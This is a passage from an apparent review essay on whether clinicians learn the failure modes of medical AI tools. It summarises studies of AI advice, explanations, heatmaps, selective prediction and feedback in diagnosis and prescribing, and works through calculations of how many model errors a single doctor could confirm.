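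*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast between experienced and inexperienced clinicians, though from far fewer decisions. The study tested ADIS, software that underlines sentences in a child's notes that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, counts the criteria it has found and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians, ten of them still in training, each reviewed four real cases and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. They used the software for two cases and worked without it on the other two.

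When ADIS was right, 62.5% of decisions were correct, and when it was wrong, 40.0% were.

| | ADIS right | ADIS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training completed | 9 of 16 correct | 4 of 6 correct |
| Still in training | 11 of 16 correct | 0 of 4 correct |
| All clinicians | 20 of 32 correct | 4 of 10 correct |

The trainees did well when the software was right and failed every time it was wrong, while qualified clinicians did about equally well in both situations. Leroy and colleagues found that this interaction between training and the software's correctness was statistically significant, but that the drop from 62.5% to 40.0% for all clinicians was not. The right-hand column, which covers the cases where the software was wrong, contains only ten decisions. Four of them were correct, all made by qualified clinicians. If training made no difference, all four correct decisions would still belong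 to qualified clinicians about 7% of the time.

Those ten decisions involved only two children. The researchers had meant to remove any mention of the final diagnosis from the files, but they left in a sentence stating that one child, whom they called River, had autism. ADIS suggested that River did not. Two of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who reviewed River's notes without it. So River's case was difficult even without wrong advice, and despite the sentence that gave away the answer. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore reflect hard cases rather than bad advice.

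Leroy and colleagues report that none of the clinicians knew anything about the system beforehand, so the qualified clinicians who went against its suggestions must have relied on the notes and their own training, or on luck. ADIS does give users some help in learning how the model works. Its suggestion depends entirely on a count of criteria, and a slider lets the user set how strictly it labels each sentence. A user who understood this could move the slider to see whether the suggestion changed. If it did, the suggestion rested on a few doubtful labels. Several participants, however, found the slider confusing.

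### Whether explanations supply model knowledge

A doctor who has never used a model might hope to learn how it behaves from its explanations. The classifier for collapsed lungs, for example, relied partly on the chest drains used to treat them. If its heatmaps had highlighted the drain on film after film, a radiologist could have worked this out and become suspicious of its negative results for patients with no drain. That would require the heatmaps to reflect how the model really works, and the radiologist to notice the pattern across films.

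Jabbour and colleagues tested something very like this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. A normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it also showed a heatmap over the chest X-ray.

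The researchers also built biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over. The accompanying heatmaps marked parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the disease. The biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The heatmaps showed evidence of the fault but gave clinicians little or no protection. However, each clinician saw only a few biased predictions, and heatmaps are hard to interpret.

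The skin study suggests that language models do no better, at least for people without medical training, even though the models can give their reasons in plain sentences. The table gives the change in these people's accuracy, in percentage points, for each way of presenting the answer.

| What members of the public saw | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
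| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations were associated with the largest gains when the model was right and the largest losses when it was wrong. Compared with the bare diagnosis, neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was significant on its own, but the gap between them was. The right-hand column looks favourable only because the model diagnosed ten of every twelve photographs correctly. In a group of cases where a model is right 40% of the time, as it is for the forty older patients, the same effects would produce a loss of about 7 points (0.4 × 13.4 − 0.6 × 21.1). An explanation that helps on average can therefore do harm within a failure mode, where the user most needs a warning.

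This is unsurprising given how Xu and colleagues produced the written explanations. An image classifier chose the diagnosis. The researchers then gave the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that can interpret images, and asked it to explain the diagnosis using only criteria it was certain of. GPT-4V had no access to what had led the classifier to its diagnosis, so it could only make a case for that diagnosis. When the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation mentioned that the two halves of the mole didn't match, which was a fair description of the mole but contained no information about the classifier's tendencies.

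Physicians reacted differently. Their accuracy rose most when the AI gave only a diagnosis and least when it added written explanations, although the difference was not significant. Their confidence, however, became more realistic. Without the AI, it had almost no relation to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08), but with written explanations the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit persisted when the model was wrong. Perhaps a physician can compare the stated reasons with the photograph and notice that they fit badly. That would help her apply her case knowledge, but it would not teach her to predict the model's next mistake.

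Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured the effect of explanations more directly. They recruited 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student read 15 patient descriptions and chose among five drugs for each, so the task was prescribing rather than diagnosis. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. GPT-4o answered 73.4% of the full set of questions correctly. Some students saw only its recommendation, while others also saw its reasoning.

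"Accuracy" in this experiment means the probability that a student placed on the right drug. When GPT-4o was right, explanations raised average accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%. Because the advice was usually right, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall. Most of the harm from wrong advice came from the advice itself, since accuracy was already very low without explanations.

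Explanations posed the greatest risk to students who had started with the right answer. When the advice agreed with them, an explanation raised the probability they gave to the right drug by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. When the advice was wrong, an explanation cut that probability from 35.7% to 21.3%. Explanations would help these students on balance only if the advice were right more than 96% of the time. The students had the case knowledge they needed, but many of them were swayed by a fluent argument for the wrong answer.

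Khanna and colleagues also calculated how reliable each student must have thought the AI was, given how far the student's opinion moved. If a student gives a drug the probability *p* before the AI recommends it, and the AI is right with probability μ, then the student's probability afterwards should be:

*p*μ / (*p*μ + (1 − *p*)(1 − μ)/4)

The formula divides by 4 because it assumes that the AI's errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs. A student who starts at 30% and knows that the AI is right 73% of the time should move to 82%. One who moves to 90% is treating the AI as if it were right 84% of the time. On average, students with explanations treated GPT-4o as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, they treated it as 83.9% and 75.8% accurate. Wrong advice persuaded students somewhat less, presumably because it conflicted with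 what they knew, but with or without explanations they trusted GPT-4o more than its record justified.

The formula also defines model knowledge precisely. A user who knows a model's error boundary uses different values of μ for different kinds of case. If she knows that the model is right only 40% of the time for a certain kind of patient, she should raise her probability that its suggestion is right from 30% to 53% instead of 82%. If she also knows which drug the model tends to miss, she should no longer assume that its errors are spread evenly, and she can move some of her probability to that drug. The explanations in this experiment raised the students' apparent trust in both good and bad advice, whereas model knowledge would have raised it for some kinds of case and lowered it for others.

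Stating the AI's uncertainty did not solve the problem. For half of the students, GPT-4o gave its two best options with percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When GPT-4o was wrong, adding an explanation lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 for students who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages worsen the harm from explanations. But students who saw percentages with an explanation gave the right drug a higher probability (11.6%) than those who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (7.3%). The percentages may have helped a little, and the explanations may have removed part of that benefit.

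Explanations can help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with an AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when it also gave explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. This gain in average accuracy is compatible with the losses Khanna and colleagues found on wrong advice. One would also expect a gain if explanations work by directing experts' attention to features they know how to judge, which again relies on case knowledge.

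### Designing a test of model knowledge

To test model knowledge, researchers would have to vary what doctors know about the model while keeping the patients and the advice the same. They could recruit two groups of doctors with equal training. One group would know the model's pattern of errors, from months of use or a short briefing, and the other would never have seen the model. Both would read the same lists and record their doubts before seeing the ECG. If the informed doctors were more doubtful only about patients who fit the pattern, they would be using model knowledge. If they were more doubtful about every patient, the briefing or experience would only have made them more cautious in general.

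None of these experiments did this. Participants in the skin study saw about two wrong suggestions each, and those in the autism study saw at most one. Khanna and colleagues drew their 15 cases at random from a bank of 817, so the errors had no pattern for the students to notice. Jabbour and colleagues built a pattern into their models but had no comparison group that knew about it. The experiments moderately support the idea that medical knowledge protects clinicians from some wrong advice, but leave open whether knowing the model would protect them further.

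When Xu and colleagues sorted the photographs in the skin study by whether the model or people had done better, they noticed that the model tended to do better when the signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when the symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected. This is a rough error boundary, drawn from selected examples after the experiment, but it is a possible starting point. Researchers could describe it to a new group of physicians and see whether they became more sceptical of the model on atypical photographs while still benefiting from its help on subtle ones. They could also vary again when the physicians see the model's answer. A doctor who relies on case knowledge needs time to form her own opinion before she sees the model's, but one who knows the boundary should be able to doubt the model's answer even when she sees it first.

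## Whether clinicians learn a model's failure modes from use

In the invented example, Dr Lind learned how her model errs by using it for a year. Real clinicians describe similar knowledge of their tools, but it is harder to show that they learned it from use or that it is correct. Two experiments published in July 2026 suggest that physicians can misjudge an AI even when they see the outcome of every case.

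### What users report

Teleradiologists read scans sent from distant hospitals, often at high speed. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 of them in a national network. All had access to CINA, a commercial program that marks suspected bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Only 12 agreed that its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 agreed that the time spent reviewing false alarms outweighed the program's benefits.

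In the free-text answers, many respondents blamed the false alarms on calcium deposits near the membrane between the two halves of the brain, streaks across the image, blur from patient movement, and artefacts next to the skull. These descriptions come close to failure modes because a radiologist can see calcium or a streak before anyone has confirmed whether the patient is bleeding, and the error is the same each time.

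The survey can't show where the respondents got these ideas. Calcium and fresh blood both look bright on a CT scan, and radiologists learn to tell them apart in training. A radiologist who had never used CINA could therefore guess that it would confuse the two. The evidence for learning from use would be stronger if users knew something they couldn't have learned from a textbook, for example that CINA often marks calcium in one part of the brain and hardly ever in another.

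Del Gaizo and colleagues also did not compare the comments with the program's output, so nobody can calculate its error rate on scans with calcification. Radiologists may overestimate that rate, because a false alarm over a calcium deposit interrupts a busy shift and is easy to remember, while they have no reason to remember the calcified scans that the program left unmarked.

Another answer suggests that users may misjudge when the program is wrong. Thirty-three of the 65 said they trusted its output when it agreed with their own reading, and only two said they trusted it when it didn't. A radiologist who always sides with herself will count every disagreement as the program's error, even when she was wrong, so her idea of where the program fails will be based partly on her own mistakes.

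### Years of overruling a program

For *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence*, Lebovitz (2019) watched 34 radiologists make more than 500 diagnostic decisions at a large American hospital, about a third of them with AI tools, and conducted 27 interviews. The radiologists who read breast and chest scans had worked for several years with programs that mark possible tumours. They firmly believed that these programs marked a lot of normal tissue and sometimes missed things a radiologist had noticed. Some senior radiologists no longer checked the marks every time, especially when they were in a hurry. Trainees, who had less experience of the programs' faults and less confidence in their own reading, consulted the programs more.

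These opinions clearly came partly from use. But the radiologists mostly described a general reputation for false alarms, which doesn't help anyone identify which scans to be suspicious of. Lebovitz also found that users' opinions became fixed early, even though a program's quality could change later without their noticing.

The radiologists judged marks wrong mainly from their own reading of the scan. The doctor who ordered the scan is usually responsible for confirming the diagnosis. A radiologist can therefore dismiss marks for years and grow more certain that they are worthless without learning how many of the dismissed spots were tumours.

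The hospital's pediatric radiologists had a tool that estimated bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, from a hand X-ray. They changed its estimate in more than 68% of cases, by one month to two and a half years. No biopsy or later event could show who was right, because the usual standard for bone age is radiologists' opinion. One radiologist who often disagreed with the tool wondered whether she was the one who couldn't read bone ages. Another suspected that the tool gave weight to wrist and forearm bones that she had learned to treat as less important than the fingers. Her hypothesis was reasonable, but she didn't know how much weight the tool gave those bones.

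Some of these radiologists also began to report bone ages in years and months, as the tool did, although they had learned from their training and reference atlas to use whole years. Users who adjust their own standard to match a model's output will disagree with it less often, even if the model has not improved.

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes a field study of the same three tasks at a major American hospital, so it probably shouldn't count as separate evidence. Studies of clinicians' experiences in other specialties can't settle the question either. One example is *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), which concerns a sepsis system. Interviews show what clinicians believe about a system, but checking whether they are right requires comparing those beliefs with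 the system's record.

### Which errors radiologists correct

Observing how clinicians handle a model's errors gives better evidence than asking clinicians about them. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A first reader marked suspicious areas, and this reader was a commercial program, Breast-SlimView, for about half of the readings and one of five radiologists for the rest. Four other radiologists then reviewed all 220 women's mammograms and could confirm, dismiss or add marks.

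When the program had marked something harmless, the second readers' response depended on what it was.

| What the program had wrongly marked | Corrected by the second reader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Macrocalcifications (larger calcium deposits) | 29 of 46 | 63% |
| Microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits) | 81 of 177 | 46% |
| Masses | 9 of 42 | 21% |

The radiologists may have known that the program tends to mark harmless calcium, but knowing how to read mammograms would produce the same figures. Larger calcium deposits are usually harmless and easy to recognise, while a mammogram alone often can't rule out cancer in a mass. A radiologist would probably dismiss a colleague's mark on a large calcium deposit just as readily. The published breakdown of false marks covers only the program's. A similar breakdown for the human readers would help to separate the two explanations.

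The second readers also had little opportunity to learn from use. Two of the four had never worked with the program, and a third had used it for less than a year. During the study, nobody told them whether their decisions were right. Before the study, all four had read a one-page summary of the program's performance and common failure modes. If they knew anything about its errors, most of them probably learned it from that page.

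The second readers treated the program differently from a colleague. After adjustment for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the program had read first. The second readers also corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who the first reader was, compared with 13.6% when they didn't.

This looks more like general scepticism than knowledge of a failure mode. On 13 occasions the second readers dismissed a cancer that the program had correctly marked, but they never dismissed one that a human first reader had marked. They seem to have been more willing to overrule the program than a human first reader, whether the program was right or wrong.

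A more direct test, similar to the one outlined earlier for model knowledge, would be to have long-term users and equally qualified newcomers predict the program's errors from unmarked scans.

### Physicians who saw every outcome

Clinicians often don't find out what happened to a patient. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) removed this obstacle by showing physicians the outcome of each case right after they made a decision.

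For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 120 physicians through Prolific, an online survey platform, and kept 105 after attention checks. They had an average of 13 years of professional experience. Each imagined treating a fictitious rare disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. The physicians saw 60 patients, 30 of whom an AI had supposedly classified as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

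The AI's labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took 50 as the correct rating for both groups, because it was the difference between the two recovery rates.

A second experiment, with 118 other physicians, was the same except that the drug did nothing. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was 0.

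| | Experiment 1, "high" group | Experiment 1, "low" group | Experiment 2, "high" group | Experiment 2, "low" group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to patients in the "high" group and rated it about 20 points more effective for them. In the second experiment, they also judged a useless drug to be substantially effective in both groups.

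The physicians in the first experiment also rated the reliability of the AI's classification, giving it an average of 3.65 on a scale from 1 (very unreliable) to 5 (very reliable). They had just seen 60 outcomes from a classification that contained no information about who would respond to the drug.

Their own decisions may have helped to mislead them. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" patients. The expected number of recoveries was therefore:

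"high" group: 26.8 × 0.7 + 3.2 × 0.2 ≈ 19.4

"low" group: 16.7 × 0.7 + 13.3 × 0.2 ≈ 14.4

About five more patients recovered in the "high" group, as a physician would expect from the AI's labels, but only because she had treated more patients in that group. If she judged the labels by counting recoveries, they would seem correct. To discover the error, she had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups, which were both about 70%.

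Because she followed the labels, she also left only about three "high" patients untreated, far too few to show how such patients do without the drug. She left about 13 "low" patients untreated, and the average rating of 51.0 for this group was almost exactly right. The physicians' mistake in the first experiment was to overrate the drug in the group they had almost always treated.

With sixty patients, chance could also have affected the results. Given the numbers treated, the recovery rates in the two groups would typically differ by about 14 percentage points by chance for any one physician, so she could reasonably have remained unsure whether the groups responded equally. But chance should favour the "low" group about as often as the "high" group, so it can't easily explain an average difference of 18.5 points in one direction across 105 physicians.

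A physician who rarely gives the drug to a group of patients after a few early failures may keep underestimating how well it works for them, because she sees too few later successes to correct her impression. In the first experiment, physicians who gave the drug to more of the "low" patients rated it higher for that group (a correlation of 0.40). This fits the explanation, but the correlation could also arise if physicians who already thought the drug worked for these patients gave it to more of them.

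In the second experiment, about 21 of the 30 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did. She left about 19 of the "low" patients untreated, and about 13 of those recovered, so she had plenty of evidence that the drug was unnecessary. The average rating of 67.6 for the "high" group is close to the 70% recovery rate, which suggests that many physicians judged the drug by the treated patients and ignored the untreated ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because treated patients in the "low" group recovered just as often, but the average rating there was 20 points lower. The label itself also seems to have influenced how the physicians judged the drug.

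### How far the result applies to diagnosis

In the experiments, physicians chose treatments for fictitious patients. They knew nothing about each patient except the AI's label, so they couldn't use knowledge of the case to question it. Physicians may therefore be less credulous at work than the experiments suggest.

Vinas and colleagues also relied on participants to report their profession, although they asked twice and Prolific had already screened for it. They didn't tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI. They accept that many physicians probably assumed someone had, and that following an established classification can be sensible when a physician knows nothing about the disease. This is a good defence of treating more "high" patients at the start, but a weaker one of the final ratings, because by then the physicians had seen 60 outcomes and were asked how well the drug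 had worked.

The physicians might have made the same mistakes if the labels had come from a human specialist or a printed guideline, but the study had no such comparison group. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made similar mistakes with a classification that the instructions did not explicitly attribute to AI. The mistakes may therefore come from how people learn from outcomes after being given an expectation, whatever its source.

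A more important limit for the question of failure modes is that the AI was equally uninformative about every patient. To learn a failure mode, a clinician has to notice that a model does worse in one kind of case than in others, and these patients had no symptoms to sort them by. The experiments tested only whether physicians revise their opinion of an AI's output when outcomes contradict it. On average, they revised it too little. Ratings for the "low" group varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 24 points in both experiments, so some physicians may have learned much more than others.

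Dr Lind might still have learned her model's pattern in a year. She had more time than these physicians and could see her patients' symptoms. But she had far fewer outcomes per patient and, like them, made decisions that affected which outcomes she saw.

### Novices who rejected wrong advice

A Chinese experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught medical trainees to judge from CT scans whether a lung nodule (a small lump) was cancerous. The trainees attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop, then classified 30 scans. In the second of two studies, one group of 80 had help from an AI on only the first 15 scans. The AI outlined the nodule, listed its features and gave a probability of cancer.

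These novices departed from the AI's classification 75.6% of the time when it was wrong and 13.8% of the time when it was right. So people with little experience reading scans, and none using this AI, could apparently tell good advice from bad.

But the figures are weaker evidence about the AI than they seem. The trainees could answer only "cancerous" or "benign", so rejecting a wrong classification always gave the right answer. A trainee who ignored the AI and read 76% of the scans correctly would also reject about 76% of its wrong classifications, and 24% of its right ones. The real trainees rejected only 13.8% of the right ones, so they did use its advice. A fair ability to read the scans is enough to explain their success with the wrong ones, though. That success also rests on very few scans, because the AI misclassified only five of the full set of 30.

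He and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the novices had developed a mental model of the diagnostic task, which is case knowledge. The later scans support that reading. Without the AI, the same group classified 87.7% of scans 16 to 30 correctly, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had its help. Knowing how the AI errs would not have helped them on these scans, so they had retained a better idea of what a cancerous nodule looks like.

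The trainees had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. The published procedure doesn't mention telling them the true diagnosis after each scan, and He and colleagues point out that an AI's prediction isn't verified feedback. A trainee who disagreed with the AI couldn't tell from that alone which of them was wrong.

Their first study gives further reason to separate the two kinds of knowledge, because seeing the AI's output beforehand helped trainees accept its correct classifications but not spot its wrong ones. Some trainees saw its output on ten example cases in the workshop before using it on 30 scans, while others used it only on the scans. Those who had seen it in the workshop disagreed with its correct classifications less often (15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8%), but the two groups disagreed with its wrong classifications about equally often (65.5% and 66.7%).

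He and colleagues did find a difference when they counted the AI as predicting cancer only if it gave a probability of at least 95%. But under that rule, if the AI gave a cancerous nodule an 80% probability of cancer, it counts as having wrongly called the nodule benign. A trainee who saw the 80% and answered "cancerous" would count as rejecting the AI's mistake, although she had probably followed its advice.

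### What learning from experience requires

Experience alone doesn't teach people a pattern. According to earlier research summarised by He and colleagues, a learner has to attend to the relevant evidence, form a rule, act on it, see the result and revise the rule. She also needs some idea of which features matter before she can learn much from her cases. For example, a doctor might connect one error with the next if she remembers that the patient was old, diabetic and nauseous, but not if she remembers only that the model was wrong.

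*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes two conditions for developing reliable intuition. The environment must contain regular patterns, and people must have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Firefighters and chess players can develop reliable intuition because their work meets these conditions well enough. People whose work doesn't meet them can become just as confident without becoming more accurate, so a clinician's certainty about her model's faults is poor evidence that she is right.

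Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, called environments of this kind "wicked". His best-known example is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for detecting typhoid before patients had clear symptoms, by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was probably infecting them, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill. The physicians in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem, because they helped to produce the recoveries that made the labels look right.

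A strong failure mode, like the one in the forty older patients, meets the requirement for a regular pattern. The requirement for feedback is harder to meet. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home with a diagnosis of gastroenteritis may hear nothing more. If the patient has a heart attack and goes to another hospital, the doctor may take the lack of news as a sign that the model's list was right.

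Even when clinicians learn how a case turned out, they may learn it too late to connect the outcome with the model. The radiologists Lebovitz observed sometimes found disease on a new scan, saw that it had already been visible on an old one, and told the colleague who had read the old scan. That colleague learns that she missed something, possibly months or years ago, but she won't learn whether the program caught it unless someone checks what it marked at the time.

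A doctor's response to the model's output also affects what she finds out. If she accepts the list of stomach complaints and orders no heart tests, she loses the quickest way to discover that the list is wrong, because an ECG and blood tests could have given her the answer within hours. The doctors who still trust the list, and so most need to learn about the pattern, are therefore the least likely to see evidence of it.

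When a program wrongly marks a calcium deposit, the radiologist can look at the spot and form an opinion at once, but she discovers that it missed a haemorrhage only if she finds the haemorrhage herself. This may be one reason why 22 comments in the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues concerned false alarms and only four concerned missed haemorrhages, although the program may also have made more false alarms. In the breast study, first readers missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in only 20. The researchers knew about the other 32 because they had biopsies and follow-up. In an ordinary clinic, those 32 readings would have looked like two readers correctly agreeing that nothing was wrong.

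Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians tend to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, especially as they come to trust a system. If the patient turns out to be ill, the incident record shows the clinician's oversight but contains no trace of the AI. They haven't tested this theory. Only four of the 65 teleradiologists said they examined a scan less thoroughly after a negative result, though people may be reluctant to admit this even anonymously. Whether or not clinicians relax in this way, a hospital that reviews its incident reports to find a model's failure modes will tend to find its false alarms and overlook its misses.

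### How many errors one clinician can confirm

The effect of incomplete feedback depends greatly on how common the symptom set is. Suppose Dr Lind sees 2,000 patients a year with the model's help. As in the earlier example, 4% of them fit the pattern and the model's list is wrong for 60% of those. She learns the true diagnosis for one patient in five. The number of errors she can confirm in a year is:

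2,000 × 0.04 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 9.6

If the symptom set occurs in only 0.2% of patients and everything else stays the same, there are 0.48 confirmed errors a year, or about one every two years.

| In one year | Symptom set in 4% of patients | Symptom set in 0.2% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who fit the pattern | 80 | 4 |
| Wrong lists | 48 | 2.4 |
| Wrong lists that she learns about | 9.6 | 0.48 |
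| Right lists that she learns about | 6.4 | 0.32 |
| Time until she knows five outcomes | About 4 months | About 6 years |

Five outcomes are still too few to rule out chance. But with the common pattern, Dr Lind would know the outcomes of about 16 cases by the end of the year, and the model would have been wrong in about ten of them. At its average error rate of 12%, she would expect two errors. The difference is strong evidence that the model is less accurate for these patients, if she has noticed what they have in common.

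A model that is wrong for 12% of 2,000 patients a year makes 240 errors, and the doctor would learn about 48 of them. About one in five of those 48 would belong to the common pattern, mixed in with other errors over twelve months, and only about one in a hundred would belong to the rare one. If she relied on memory, she could easily miss the common pattern and would have almost no chance of noticing the rare one. The hospital might well replace the model before she had seen five cases of the rare pattern.

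The calculation also assumes that she is equally likely to hear about right and wrong lists. Suppose instead that patients with a missed heart attack usually end up at another hospital, so she learns about only one in 20 of the wrong lists but one in four of the right ones. Among the 80 patients who fit the common pattern, she would then hear of 2.4 wrong lists and 8 right ones on average. The model would seem to be wrong for 23% of these patients, when the true figure is 60%. More years of the same feedback would make her more confident in the wrong figure. If patients instead came back mainly when something had gone wrong, she would overestimate how often the model is wrong.

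One doctor could therefore plausibly learn a common and strong pattern in about a year if she follows up her patients and tracks their symptoms. If a pattern occurs in only 0.2% of patients, ten doctors with the same workload would together confirm about five errors a year, but each would see too few to recognise the pattern unless they pooled their records.

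## Knowing what the model should have selected instead

A correction is the diagnosis or finding that the model should have given instead. When there are only two possible answers, as there were for the trainees judging lung nodules, anyone who knows that the model is wrong also knows the correction. When the model gives a list of possible diagnoses, a clinician can know that all of them are wrong without knowing the right one. Dr Lind may be sure that a patient doesn't have gastroenteritis, reflux or a viral illness and still have dozens of other conditions to choose from.

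After a year with the model, she can narrow the choice, because 18 of its 24 wrong lists for the older patients missed a heart attack. If she keeps the model's list, adds heart attack and tests for it, she will be considering the right diagnosis for 34 of the 40 patients. She would gain little by replacing the list with "heart attack" every time, since she would be right for 18 patients and the model's list is already right for 16.

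### What a correction looks like

The form of the correction depends on what is wrong with the output.

| What is wrong | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The right diagnosis is on the list but too low | Heart attack comes fourth, below three stomach complaints | Move it to the top and test for it first |
| The right diagnosis is missing | The list contains only stomach complaints and a virus | Add heart attack |
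| The model reports a finding where there is none | A harmless thyroid cyst flagged as a likely cancer | "Benign cyst", with the features that show it |
| The evidence supports no diagnosis yet | Reflux named as the cause an hour after the symptoms began | Leave the diagnosis open and name the test that would settle it |

The easiest error to correct is usually a correct diagnosis ranked too low on the model's list, because the doctor only has to recognise it. If the diagnosis is missing from the list, she has to think of it herself, which she can't do if she has never heard of the disease.

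A doctor who corrects a model's false finding has to defend the claim that nothing is wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who overrides a thyroid cancer flag. She has to justify not doing a biopsy, and the patient may come to harm if the flag was right. Her case is stronger if she can name what the model mistook for cancer.

Sometimes the model should have left the diagnosis open. For example, a patient's first ECG and blood test may be normal because it is too early for them to show a heart attack. If the model answered "reflux", correcting that to "heart attack" would replace one premature diagnosis with another. The model should have answered "not yet known" and given a time for repeating the tests. Some models can give this kind of answer. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of virtual urgent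 care in which the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases.

### Doubt without a correction

In selective prediction, software hides the predictions that are likely to be wrong and leaves those decisions to the clinician. She learns that the model is unreliable on that decision, but not what the right answer is. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested how 259 hospital clinicians respond to this method. Most were physicians, and the rest were mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

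Each clinician read nine cases of sudden breathing failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were contributing, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three diseases, or none. The first three cases had no AI predictions. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's predictions, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones.

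The researchers used the known diagnoses to pick out 28 unreliable predictions from the model's 135, rather than building software to find them. Only about 10% of the 28 were right. A real system, which wouldn't know the diagnoses, would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones. The table gives the clinicians' results on the questions those 28 predictions addressed.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
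|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnostic decisions | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diseases missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diseases diagnosed when absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Hiding the predictions restored most of the diagnostic accuracy lost to wrong predictions, but only about half of the lost treatment accuracy. It also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. Compared with having no AI, they missed 18% more diagnoses (46% instead of 39%) and 35% more treatments. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. Overall diagnostic accuracy barely changed because clinicians also made fewer diagnoses of diseases the patient didn't have.

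Before using this version, clinicians had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still took it to mean the patient didn't. Clinicians may instead have concentrated on the diseases that still had a visible score. They also rated these cases as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI.

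About nine in ten of the hidden predictions were wrong. Each one answered a yes-or-no question, so a clinician who knew this and reversed them all would have been right about 90% of the time. No hospital could do this in practice, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. The message told clinicians only that they had to decide without the model, whereas a clinician who knows that a model tends to miss heart failure in a certain kind of patient knows which way to adjust.

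### Fixing what is there and adding what is missing

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment from before today's language models that compared how well people correct a wrong suggestion with how well they supply a missing one. The 18 participants had clinical training, though 14 were still medical students. Their task was to mark the medical terms in patients' notes and link each one to the right label in a vocabulary of more than 400,000.

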